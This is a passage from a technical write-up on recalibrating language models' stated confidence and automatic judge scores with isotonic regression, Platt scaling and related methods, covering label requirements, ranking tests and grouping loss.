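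Recalibration also shrank the gap between the best and worst systems' averages from 29% to 13%. The researchers attribute this to the maps raising low scores but being unable to raise a 5, the top of the scale. Imperfect agreement between the jury and the specialists probably contributed too (ρ was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on what they were scoring). When agreement on single cases is loose, the average human score rises only slowly with the jury's score, so the fitted map is shallow. A shallow map shrinks real differences between systems along with the noise, even though averaging over hundreds of cases has already removed much of that noise. The recalibrated gaps may therefore understate how far apart the systems are.

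### When one map does not fit every system

A shared map ranks systems correctly only if a given score means about the same thing for each of them. The clinical study could not check this closely for individual models because its 300 human scores of model diagnoses covered 23 models, an average of 13 each.

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing whether a map fitted on one system's responses is accurate for the others. They collect perhaps 50 to 200 true scores for each other system and compute the average difference between the true and recalibrated scores. In their own test, three systems passed. The fourth, which had instructions to give unhelpful answers, failed because the map overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last, since its recalibrated average was about 0.48 and the others' were about 0.75. A much smaller error can reverse the order of two close systems.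 When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the recalibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average, which is enough to put it above a rival that was really 0.05 better, if the map was accurate for the rival.

If some of every system's responses are labelled, an analyst can correct each system's average score separately. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this by averaging the scores on the unlabelled responses and adding the average of true value minus score on the labelled ones. Suppose a system's scores average 0.70 on its unlabelled responses and 0.68 on its labelled ones, and the true values of the labelled ones average 0.55. The estimate is 0.70 + (0.55 − 0.68) = 0.57.

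This correction removes bias, but it can be very noisy if the automatic scores are on a different scale from the labels. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) therefore recalibrates the scores first. One of its tests ranks eight language models by how often people preferred their responses, using automatic scores from several public evaluator models. The table gives the average ρ between the estimated and true rankings, by the number of labels per model.

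| Method | 25 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI with raw scores | 0.265 | 0.456 | 0.579 |
| AIPW with raw scores | 0.268 | 0.468 | 0.631 |
| Labels alone | 0.606 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| LinearCal | 0.599 | 0.846 | 0.941 |
| AutoCal | 0.600 | 0.845 | 0.941 |

AIPW is an older method, related to PPI, that averages the cheap scores over the labelled responses as well. With raw scores, both methods ranked the models far worse than using the labels alone. Recalibrating the scores fixed this, but the rankings were still no better than those from the labels alone.

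Neither of the recalibrated methods in the table is purely isotonic. LinearCal fits a separate straight line for each model, which is why it can change the ranking here. AutoCal uses cross-validation to choose among AIPW with unchanged scores, a straight line, a smooth increasing curve and isotonic regression. The purely isotonic method, IsoCal, is missing from the ranking results but appears in the test of how accurately each method estimates the models' win rates. With 400 labels, its mean squared error was about 2% lower than that of the labels alone and almost the same as LinearCal's, so its rankings would probably have been similar to LinearCal's.

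The gain over the labels alone is small because a least-squares line or an isotonic map has the same average as the labels it was fitted on. The final estimate for a system can therefore differ from its average label only as far as the scores show that the unlabelled responses are better or worse than the labelled ones. Van der Laan and van der Laan found that scores for human preference showed little of this difference. Scores for whether an answer was correct were more useful, and with them LinearCal reduced the mean squared error by about 10%.

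## How many labelled examples are needed, and how to test the gain

Correcting general overconfidence takes far fewer labels than finding where a ranking is wrong. Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.9 but only 60% of its answers are right. With 100 labelled answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.05, so the 30-point gap is easy to detect. But suppose the analyst suspects that answers marked 0.9 are right 50% of the time and answers marked 0.8 are right 60% of the time, which would justify merging the two groups. Only labels at those two values help test this, and the analyst needs about 200 at each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

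### How fast the error shrinks

The typical error of an isotonic map shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labelled items, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. This rate holds under the standard assumptions that the items are independent, the true probability rises smoothly with the reported probability, and the reported probabilities take many different values.

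A rough calculation explains the rate. Isotonic regression estimates the curve at any point by averaging the outcomes of m neighbouring items. This leaves a random error of about σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. It also blurs the curve, because the true probability rises from one end of the block to the other. If it climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over all the items, it rises by m/n within the block. Wider blocks reduce the random error and increase the blurring. The two are equal when m^(3/2) = σn, so m grows like n^(2/3) and the error shrinks like n^(−1/3). With σ = 0.45, the figures are:

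| Labels | Items averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 0.06 |
| 8,000 | 235 | 0.03 |

The sampling error of a Platt curve shrinks faster, in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times the labels halve it. But if the true curve does not have the shape Platt scaling assumes, some error remains no matter how many labels the analyst collects.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026), a study of when to pass a query from a small model to a larger one, uses the same theory to derive how fast the ECE shrinks. The mean squared error of the map shrinks like n^(−2/3). The ECE is no larger than the map's average absolute error, which is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so the ECE shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). Kotte fitted a map on 22,500 labelled search queries, which lowered the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.08.

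The error shrinks faster if the true curve is a staircase with few steps. For k flat pieces, *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) bounds the mean squared error by 4(kσ²/n) · log(en/k), where e ≈ 2.718. Knowing in advance where the steps are would give an error of about kσ²/n, so not knowing increases the error by at most a factor of about 4 log(en/k). The analyst does not need to know whether the true curve has few steps, because *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) proves that a bound of this kind exceeds the usual rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

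The recalibration map for a language model is often close to a staircase because the model outputs few distinct probabilities. If it outputs only 20, the map has at most 20 steps. Once each common probability has plenty of labelled examples, quadrupling the number of examples halves the error.

### How many blocks to expect

The number of blocks determines how many ties the map creates and how many labels support each fitted value. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) showed in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that n single 0/1 labels can produce at most about 0.88 · n^(2/3) blocks. The exact maximum for 100 labels is 20 blocks, and the formula gives about 88 for 1,000 labels.

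The limit exists because each block's value is a fraction, the number of true items divided by the size of the block, and no two blocks can share a value. Blocks of one item can only have the values 0 and 1. A block of two can add 1/2, and blocks of three can add 1/3 and 2/3. Further values require larger blocks, which use more labels. With 18 labels, there can be at most seven blocks, with values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1.

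Real data should produce far fewer blocks. In theory, the expected number is of order n^(1/3) when outcomes have normally distributed noise, and Rossellini and colleagues think, based on their simulations, that the same holds for 0/1 labels. Groeneboom (2010), in *Vertices of the least concave majorant of Brownian motion with parabolic drift*, proves this rate for a related estimator and finds that the variance of the count is about half its mean. So if the expected number is 10, the actual number will usually be between about 6 and 14.

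When the scores carry no information, the expected number of blocks grows only like the logarithm of n, the number of labels. For 100 labels, the logarithm and the cube root of n are both about 5, so a map with five blocks is no evidence that the scores are informative.

The limit on the number of blocks also bounds the calibration error. A block's value is a sample mean, so it is less accurate when the block has fewer items. Adding up the errors over k blocks gives an ECE on new items of at most about √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound is n^(−1/6) for the largest possible k, and n^(−1/3) again when k is near n^(1/3). Rossellini and colleagues thus prove that the ECE tends to zero for any source of 0/1 outcomes, even if accuracy does not rise with the reports. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because it gives every report its own value and its curve may have the wrong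 shape.

The guarantee is little help in choosing a sample size. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, even a million labels give a bound above 1, the largest possible ECE.

### Vote shares and single labels

An item that many people have labelled tells the analyst more than an item with one label, though the advantage has a limit. Suppose that, among items with the same report, the true frequencies average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. A single 0/1 label then has a variance of 0.25. The average of m labels on one item has a variance of

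0.04 + 0.21/m

The 0.04 part of the variance comes from real differences between items, which extra labels on the same item cannot reduce. The rest comes from the choice of annotators. With five annotators the variance is 0.082, so the item is worth about three single-label items. With 100 annotators the variance is 0.042, and the item is worth about six.

If every label costs the same, labelling 1,000 items once each is better than labelling 10 items 100 times each. Where vote shares already exist, as they do for the 200 pairs on which Woodrow and Piech fitted their maps, using them requires no extra labelling.

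Less noise also means fewer ties. In a study of insurance pricing, *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023) prove that the expected number of blocks rises as the noise falls, provided the scores put the items in the right order. In their example with 100 points, the fit has 13 blocks when the noise is high and 46 when it is a tenth as large. If each point had a single 0/1 label, the fit could have at most 20 blocks.

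### A thousand labels or a hundred

A common rule of thumb is to prefer Platt scaling until about a thousand labels are available, advice usually credited to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005). *Accurate Probability Calibration for Multiple Classifiers* (Zhong and Kwok, 2013) cites the same work for the warning that isotonic regression overfits when calibration data are limited. The advice came from work on conventional classifiers, but recent tests on language models have had good results with far fewer labels.

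Hayes and colleagues fitted both kinds of map on 100 labels. They recalibrated the scores of Pinocchio, a small model they had trained to judge other models' answers, so these results do not directly concern stated confidence. The main test used 25 random splits of the data and four models whose answers were not in Pinocchio's training data. A second test used three models whose answers were in that data, and a third used subject areas left out of it.

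| Test with about 100 labels | Raw ECE | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new models | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| Three known models | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| New subject areas | 0.271 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both removed most of the error when it was large. Isotonic regression did better on each of the four new models, by 0.014 to 0.023, but no better on average for the known models and clearly worse on the new subject areas. The experiment shows that 100 labels can be enough to improve on the raw scores, but not that isotonic regression generally beats Platt scaling at that size, which is the comparison the old rule is about.

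The way Hayes and colleagues implemented Platt scaling may explain part of isotonic regression's lead over it. For stated confidence, they applied Platt scaling's S-shaped curve to the probabilities instead of their logits, and kept scikit-learn's default penalty on the slope. If they did the same with 100 labels, the penalty could have made the slope about a third too shallow.

ECE also favours isotonic regression, because it does not penalise ties and chance inflates it more for a score with many values. On 550 test items, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over 15 bins would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 from chance alone, compared with about 0.03 for a score with only five values. The test sets for the three known models had between 473 and 624 responses, so much of the remaining 0.06 may be noise.

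Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labels. They recalibrated token probabilities and other scores of five open models on school mathematics problems. The hardest of their three datasets needed the fewest labels, likely because easy datasets contain few mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time, 50 labels include only two or three wrong answers, which is too few to show which scores go with mistakes. The number of labels for the rarer outcome therefore matters as well as the total. Labels from another dataset are a risky substitute, since Ma and colleagues found that a map fitted on one dataset or model could work on another but fail in the reverse direction.

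A learning curve in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how similar the two methods can be. The table gives the mean absolute error of recalibrated art-critique scores on 155 test items. The error before recalibration was 0.454. The ± figures show the variation over 30 random choices of the labels.

| Labels | Isotonic | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
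| 50 | 0.461 ± 0.023 | 0.457 ± 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.445 ± 0.014 | 0.450 ± 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.443 ± 0.010 | 0.447 ± 0.004 |
| 295 | 0.449 | 0.446 |

With 50 labels, both methods did slightly worse on average than no recalibration. With more labels, the better-performing method changed twice, but the differences between the two were smaller than the variation in the results. The clearest difference was that the isotonic result depended more on which labels were in the sample.

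### Labels for a better ranking

There is much less evidence on how many labels are needed to improve a ranking. With 100 labels, isotonic regression lowered Pinocchio's AUROC for all three known models: from 0.878 to 0.865 for GPT-5-mini, from 0.875 to 0.870 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.869 to 0.864 for Qwen3.5. Platt scaling left all three AUROCs unchanged. In the art study, ρ fell from 0.450 to 0.446 with 295 labels, well within the noise.

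More labels reduce the losses caused by chance ties, but they do not turn those losses into gains. Isotonic regression can improve a ranking based on a single score only if accuracy truly falls as the reported probability rises over some range, and there are enough labels in that range to detect the fall. This can take hundreds of labels for a single pair of values, as in the example of answers marked 0.8 and 0.9.

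When a score combines several probabilities, even a correction of their general scale can change the ranking. Woodrow and Piech's large gains with 200 pairs are encouraging, but they come from one sample size. A learning curve for ρ at 50, 100, 200 and 500 labels would be better evidence.

### What too few labels do

Small development sets produce wide blocks, which tie many items. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. Platt scaling kept every level and had about the same ECE. Some of this merging may be correct, since the accuracy of small models may not rise with their stated confidence. But with only five levels, a user who wants the model to answer the most reliable 60% of questions may have to settle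 for 45% or 80%, because no cut-off falls in between.

With few labels, the fitted end values are also more likely to be exactly 0 or 1, even when many items share a report. Suppose answers with the highest report are right 90% of the time. If ten items in the development set have that report, all ten are right in 35% of samples, and the top block then gets the value 1. With 30 such items, this happens in 4% of samples.

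*Beyond ECE* (2026) tested recalibration of a conventional classifier on 15 datasets, using an index that flags high confidence in wrong predictions. The raw scores were risky on 6 datasets, the Platt-scaled scores on 3, and the isotonic scores on 11, even though isotonic regression is effective at reducing ECE. The paper attributes the added risk to end blocks with values of exactly 0 or 1.

### Remedies for small samples

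Platt scaling on the logits is the simplest remedy, with only two parameters to fit. It is a sensible default with fewer than a few hundred labels, particularly when the reported probabilities are too high throughout. Isotonic regression is worth trying if a plot of the labelled data shows a plateau or a jump that an S-curve cannot fit.

An analyst who wants to keep the isotonic fit can set a minimum block size. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* points out that its binning method requires at least ten items per bin, while isotonic regression has no such minimum. Merging every block of fewer than ten items with a neighbour imposes the same limit. This makes the values at the ends less extreme but creates more ties.

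Centred isotonic regression removes most ties. It assigns each block's value to the average report in the block and draws straight lines between these centres. In the eight-item example used earlier, the 1/3 block is centred at 0.47 and the 1/2 block at 0.75. A report of 0.50 becomes 0.35 and a report of 0.60 becomes 0.41. The ordinary fit gave 0.33 for both.

Other methods smooth the steps. Zhong and Kwok list moving averages, kernel estimators and smoothing splines, and propose a penalty on differences between the fitted values of items with similar scores. They tested the penalty on combinations of classifiers, with 1,000 labelled items for calibration. It lowered the Brier score in all ten comparisons, but by no more than 0.0013.

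Averaging over resamples works with any isotonic software. The analyst draws perhaps 200 samples from the development set with replacement, fits a map to each and averages the maps. The average never decreases, because none of the maps does. Its steps are small, because the blocks begin and end in different places in each sample. Averaging also makes some end values less extreme, since a single item at the end of the range is missing from about 37% of the samples.

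Centring restores the original order inside the tied blocks, and averaging largely does too. This keeps correct distinctions that a small sample would have erased, but it also brings back ranking errors that ties would have partly corrected. An analyst who hopes that ties will improve a ranking needs more labels, because a smoother fit removes the ties.

### Agreement instead of labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fit an isotonic map without any labels of right and wrong. Their method has three steps:

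1. Sample two answers from the model to each question in a development set.
2. Record 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they do not.
3. Fit isotonic regression from the confidence score of the first answer to these 0/1 values.

After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. A single comparison is a very noisy measure of how consistent the model is on one question, but the map averages over many questions. This method used at most 800 sampled answers and had a lower ECE than two regression models trained on consistency estimates from 8,000 answers, 20 per question. Those models had no separate recalibration step, which probably explains part of the difference.

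Zollo and colleagues tested the method on 36 combinations of models and datasets, with 400 questions for each fit. It lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. The AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647, so the map improved calibration without improving the ranking.

The fitted values estimate self-consistency, the chance that the model would give the same answer again. A wrong answer that the model gives nine times out of ten has a self-consistency of 0.9. The guarantee that Zollo and colleagues adopt from Rossellini and colleagues also covers self-consistency, and they say it is not tight at their sample sizes. The error relative to the truth is at most the error relative to self-consistency plus the average gap between self-consistency and accuracy. The final ECE was 0.045 on mathematics problems and 0.094 on factual questions.

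The map can also worsen calibration on new data. A map fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another had an average ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the raw token probabilities. Even 50 to 100 true labels would let users check whether agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy on their task.

### Testing a gain in ranking

Suppose ρ rises from 0.50 to 0.53 after recalibration. Whether this is a real gain depends first on the size of the test set. If two rankings are unrelated and have no ties, the variance of ρ is exactly 1/(n − 1). For 90 items the standard error is 1/√89 = 0.106, and for 500 items it is 1/√499 = 0.045. It is somewhat smaller when the true correlation is higher:

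| Test items | Standard error at ρ = 0 | Approximate standard error at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.106 | 0.085 |
| 155 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

A rise of 0.03 in ρ is smaller than the standard error of a single ρ on 500 items, which is about 0.045. The rise may still be real, because the raw and recalibrated scores rank the same items, so most of the sampling error affects both values of ρ equally. If the two values have a correlation of r across repeated samples, the standard error of their difference is √(2(1 − r)) times that of one value. With r = 0.98, the standard error of the difference is 0.009. If the two scores were tested on separate sets of items, it would be 0.064.

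A paired bootstrap estimates the standard error of the difference without a formula:

1. Set aside a test set before fitting anything, and keep all responses to one question on the same side of the split.
2. Fit the isotonic map and a Platt map on the development set.
3. Compute ρ on the test set for the raw score, the isotonic version and the Platt version.
4. Draw a sample of the test items with replacement, compute all three values of ρ on that sample, and record the differences. Repeat this 2,000 times.
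5. Take the middle 95% of the recorded differences as the interval for each gain.

If the test items come in groups, such as 28 emotion labels for one comment, the analyst should resample whole groups, because treating related items as independent would make the interval too narrow. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark where models state the probability of a biological hypothesis given the results of earlier experiments. It resamples whole episodes, each consisting of one hypothesis and its evidence.

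Comparing isotonic regression with Platt scaling helps to explain a gain. On a single score, Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, as Igoe and colleagues note, so any gain from isotonic regression comes from the ties it creates. On a combined score, if both methods give the same gain, it comes from correcting the general scale, and Platt scaling, the simpler map, is enough.

The bootstrap treats the fitted map as fixed, although a different set of 100 labels would have produced a different map. Repeating the whole procedure over several random splits, as Hayes and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on the development set. An analyst who tries several maps should choose one before looking at the test set, because the best of several results on the same items will look better than it is.

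### Maps from different folds

When labels are scarce, an analyst may use cross-validation instead of a separate test set, recalibrating each of five folds with a map fitted on the other four. Calculating ρ on all the recalibrated values together is a mistake, because they come from five different maps. One map may turn 0.80 into 0.55 while another turns 0.78 into 0.60, which reverses two items that no single map could reverse. The same can happen with Platt scaling.

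These reversals can also be biased against the method. For example, if ten items have identical reports and five are true, the raw reports have an AUROC of 0.5 because they are all tied. When each item is recalibrated with a map fitted on the other nine, the map for a true item is fitted on four true items and five false ones, so it returns 4/9. The map for a false item returns 5/9. Every false item then ranks above every true one, and the AUROC falls to 0. Larger folds weaken the effect but don't remove it.

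To avoid this problem, the analyst can compute the change in ρ or AUROC within each fold, where all items share one map, and average the five changes. Each fold needs enough items, because ρ on 20 items has a standard error of more than 0.2. The analyst can then fit one map on all the labels for later use.

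## Ranking errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge

More labels make an isotonic map more accurate, but they cannot add information that the model's reported probabilities lack. If a model reports 0.8 both for questions it always gets right and for questions it usually gets wrong, every map gives both kinds the same value. A formula separates this error from the error that recalibration can remove.

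### Splitting the error in two

Let s be the reported probability for an item, q its true probability, and r(s) the average of q among all items reported at s. With E for the average over items, the mean squared error of the reports is

E(s − q)² = E(s − r(s))² + E(q − r(s))²

The first term is the error of scale, the distance between each report s and r(s), the average of the true values q among items with that report. The second term measures how much q varies among items with the same report. The cross term is zero because s − r(s) is the same for all items with a given report, and their values of q − r(s) average zero.

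Suppose a model reports 0.8 for four questions whose true probabilities are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The true probabilities average 0.6, so the first term is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Each true probability differs from that average by 0.4, so the second term is 0.4² = 0.16.

Recalibration replaces s with some function f(s), and the error becomes

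E(f(s) − q)² = E(f(s) − r(s))² + E(q − r(s))²

The recalibration function appears only in the first term. The best possible function turns 0.8 into 0.6 and leaves an error of 0.16, whether it comes from Platt scaling, isotonic regression or a lookup table that need not preserve order. Isotonic regression can also leave part of the first term, because its output cannot decrease where r(s) does.

The averages in the formula cover all the items the model might receive. In a small test set where every item has a different report, r(s) equals q for each item, so the second term is zero even if the reports are random. Estimating this term requires many items at each report, or some way of grouping similar items.

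### Grouping loss

Statisticians call the second term the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated cancer-risk score. Of the people who score 0.6, 60% have cancer, but the rate might be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another.

With 0/1 outcomes, the Brier score also includes the variance of the outcomes, called the irreducible loss. For the four questions it averages 0.08, so the Brier score after recalibration is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. Four questions that all had a true probability of 0.6 would also score 0.24, with no grouping loss. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the Brier score whether a better ranking is possible.

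Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping loss by splitting the items at each score into regions with similar features. If two equally large regions at a score of 0.7 have outcome rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences within each region. Scores usually have to be binned first, which inflates the estimate. Items in a bin differ partly because their scores differ, so the method subtracts that part.

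Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to language models. They asked two small models roughly 10,000 questions of each of three kinds, drawn from a public knowledge base, and had the models state probabilities for their answers. Their scores include the squared error twice, once for "right" and once for "wrong", so the table halves them. The last column is the Brier score minus the two losses.

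| Questions | Model | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years | LLaMA-7B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Founders | LLaMA-7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Composers | LLaMA-7B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.048 | 0.12 |

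Most of the error was in the scale of the probabilities, so recalibration would have helped these models a great deal. The detected grouping loss looks small, but the remainder also includes any grouping loss that the regions missed. Birth years are recorded facts, so someone with an encyclopaedia could mark every answer with certainty. Relative to that person's knowledge, the whole remainder is grouping loss and none of it is irreducible.

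Some of this loss comes from differences between groups that an analyst can identify. When Chen and colleagues scored Mistral's answers by their consistency, the scores were fairly well calibrated for answers about American and French people but very badly for answers about almost all Indian and Chinese people. Fitting a separate map for each nationality can correct such differences because it uses information missing from the score.

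An ordinary calibration plot may not show the problem. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) studies cases in which two subgroups have opposite errors that cancel at every score. One of its audits trains a regression on 500 labelled prompts to predict the outcome minus the score from subgroup membership. An analyst can do the same with any feature that might matter, such as topic or question length. If the predictions remain accurate on separate labelled items, the scores leave out information that the feature contains.

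### Repeating the prompt

A model can misrank items because the probabilities it reports vary at random or because it makes the same mistakes every time. Averaging several reports reduces only the random errors, so repeating the prompt helps tell the two causes apart.

Woodrow and Piech ran this test on GPT-5.2. For each of 50 word pairs from their association dataset, they asked the model ten times how likely people are to give the second word in response to the first. They turned caching off so that the service could not return a stored answer.

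| Comparison | Spearman's ρ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One run with another | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| One run with the human data | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Average of ten runs with the human data | 0.44 | |

For a typical pair, the standard deviation of the probability across runs was 35% of the mean, so a pair that averaged 0.10 would often get 0.07 or 0.13. The order of the pairs changed much less, because the probabilities of different pairs were further apart than that.

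A formula from the theory of measurement shows how much averaging could achieve. Suppose each run gives a stable value plus independent noise. The correlation between two runs is then the share of the variance that is stable, and noise lowers the correlation with the truth by a factor equal to the square root of that share. Removing all the noise would therefore raise 0.43 to

0.43 / √0.86 ≈ 0.46

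The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. The next table applies it to a model whose single runs have a ρ of 0.43 with the truth, for several levels of agreement between runs.

| Agreement between runs | Average of 10 runs | With all noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

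Agreement was 0.86, so ten runs could remove little of the misranking, and Woodrow and Piech conclude that the errors are systematic. If agreement had been 0.30, most of the misranking would have been noise, and ten runs would have removed much of it.

With only 50 pairs, the correlation of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.12. On 500 pairs, the same prompt and model gave a correlation of 0.33. The comparison between one run and ten is more reliable than the correlation itself, because all the runs rank the same pairs.

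Errors in the human data also count as systematic in this test, because they are the same in every run. About 150 people responded to each cue word, so the order of rare responses is partly due to chance. If figures from a second group of participants correlated at 0.90 with those from the first, dividing by √0.90 would raise the correlation of 0.46 to 0.49, which would still leave the model's ranking far from perfect.

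### Repeats on other models

Woodrow and Piech repeated the prompt on only one model. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models and people represent abstract concepts, ran the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT 100 times. The average of ten runs had a correlation of 0.309 with human data. Averaging in the other 90 raised it only to 0.322, so nearly all the remaining disagreement was consistent across runs.

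Later models are not always so consistent. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents decide whether returns were predictable in simulated financial data, with three runs on each sample. For the models it calls Opus, Sol and Terra, variation between runs on the same sample accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision, compared with about 14% in Woodrow and Piech's test. On samples with no real pattern, all three runs reached the same conclusion 80% of the time for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for the older Qwen3-32B.

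These percentages show that an analyst should measure consistency for each model and task. They are not evidence that newer models report probabilities less consistently, because a yes/no decision at the end of a long analysis has more chances to vary than a single stated probability.

For tests of generated code, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem. The analyst uses the pilot to split the variance into differences between problems and differences between runs, and then decides whether more runs per problem are worthwhile. If they are not, the remaining runs should go to new problems. The same plan suits stated probabilities. Two runs on 500 items take as many runs in total as ten runs on 100, but they measure both the agreement between runs and the correlation with the truth on five times as many items.

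### Giving the model examples

A model might make consistent mistakes because it gives the wrong kind of number, and a few solved examples could correct that. Woodrow and Piech added three or eight such examples to the same prompt and measured how well the model ranked conditional probabilities on 80 pairs from each of two datasets.

| Prompt | Words, GPT-5.2 | Words, Claude | ChaosNLI, GPT-5.2 | ChaosNLI, Claude |
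|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 3 examples | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 8 examples | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

No version was consistently better. Each figure on Words has a standard error of about 0.1, so the test could easily miss a gain of 0.05. But the results make it unlikely that examples would close most of the gap.

Yang and colleagues found a similarly mixed effect when they gave three examples to models that were predicting their own success. The Brier score improved slightly for all three models on school mathematics problems but worsened for all three on trivia questions, rising from 0.246 to 0.272 for Qwen3-8B. The Brier score depends on both the scale of the probabilities and their order, so these results are weaker evidence about ranking than the figures from Woodrow and Piech.

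Solved examples show the model the format and the usual size of an answer. They contain no facts about the next item, so they should help little when the model lacks those facts.

### Supplying the missing facts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) allows a more direct test, because the analyst can replace one of its two parts with true values. Woodrow and Piech kept the models' conditional probabilities and replaced the base rates with the true ones. The table gives ρ with the true PMI.

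| Method | Base rates | Words, GPT-5.2 | Words, Claude | GoEmotions, GPT-5.2 | GoEmotions, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Split | Model's | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| | True | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| PromptNCE | Model's | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| | True | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

For PromptNCE with Claude on Words, using the true base rates raised ρ from 0.69 to 0.85, while recalibration raised it only to 0.76. True base rates correct both the scale and the order of the model's estimates, so this comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of order. But for the same method and model on Words, recalibrating both the base rates and the conditionals did no better than recalibrating the conditionals alone. The gain from 0.76 to 0.85 therefore probably comes from ranking the words correctly by frequency.

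The missing facts were specific to the dataset. A model may accurately estimate how common "push" is in English but not how often people say it in a word-association study. Those facts also mattered more than anything the model contributed. Ranking the Words pairs by true base rate alone gives a ρ of 0.86, so PromptNCE's conditional probabilities added nothing to the 0.85. Direct-Split with Claude reached 0.89, slightly above the base-rate ranking.

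On GoEmotions, recalibration improved PromptNCE's ranking more than using true base rates did, which suggests that the scale of the conditional probabilities was the larger problem. An analyst can run both tests to see which problem is larger in a given score.

### More samples of the same mistake

Drawing more samples makes scores based on agreement between sampled answers more precise, but the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to question A in 90% of attempts and the right answer to question B in 70%. With enough samples, the scores approach 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so the wrong answer ranks above the right one. With only a few samples, B would sometimes rank first by chance.

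Yang and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, using 5, 10 and 20 samples. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered the Brier score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, but the gains shrank quickly. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, the score was 0.161 with 5 samples, 0.130 with 10 and 0.114 with 20, so the second doubling brought about half the gain of the first. If that pattern continued, unlimited samples would still leave a Brier score of about 0.10. Olmo's recalibrated stated confidence scored 0.014 on the same questions.

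In the other two combinations, both with gpt-oss-20b, more samples made the score worse, raising it from 0.127 to 0.141 on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues explain that when the most frequent answer is wrong, confidence in that answer converges to a high value. Much of this is an error of scale, though, which a recalibration map could correct.

Hayes and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread over groups as uncertainty. They measured AUROC, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. On 700 hard questions answered by LLaMA-3.1-8B, the method's AUROC was 0.476 with 10 samples, 0.486 with 20 and 0.477 with 40. Each standard error is close to 0.03, so none of these results differs clearly from chance. The method was also near chance for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.489.

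The same software reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, where answers are short and LLaMA's samples varied more usefully, which rules out a simple programming error. Consistent mistakes may still explain only part of the failure on hard questions. Hayes and colleagues also point to the tool for comparing meanings, which was trained on pairs of short sentences and works badly on answers several paragraphs long. It may fail to group correct answers that use different words, or group different wrong answers together. Better grouping might therefore improve the result even if more samples do not.

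### Recalibrating judgments of scientific evidence

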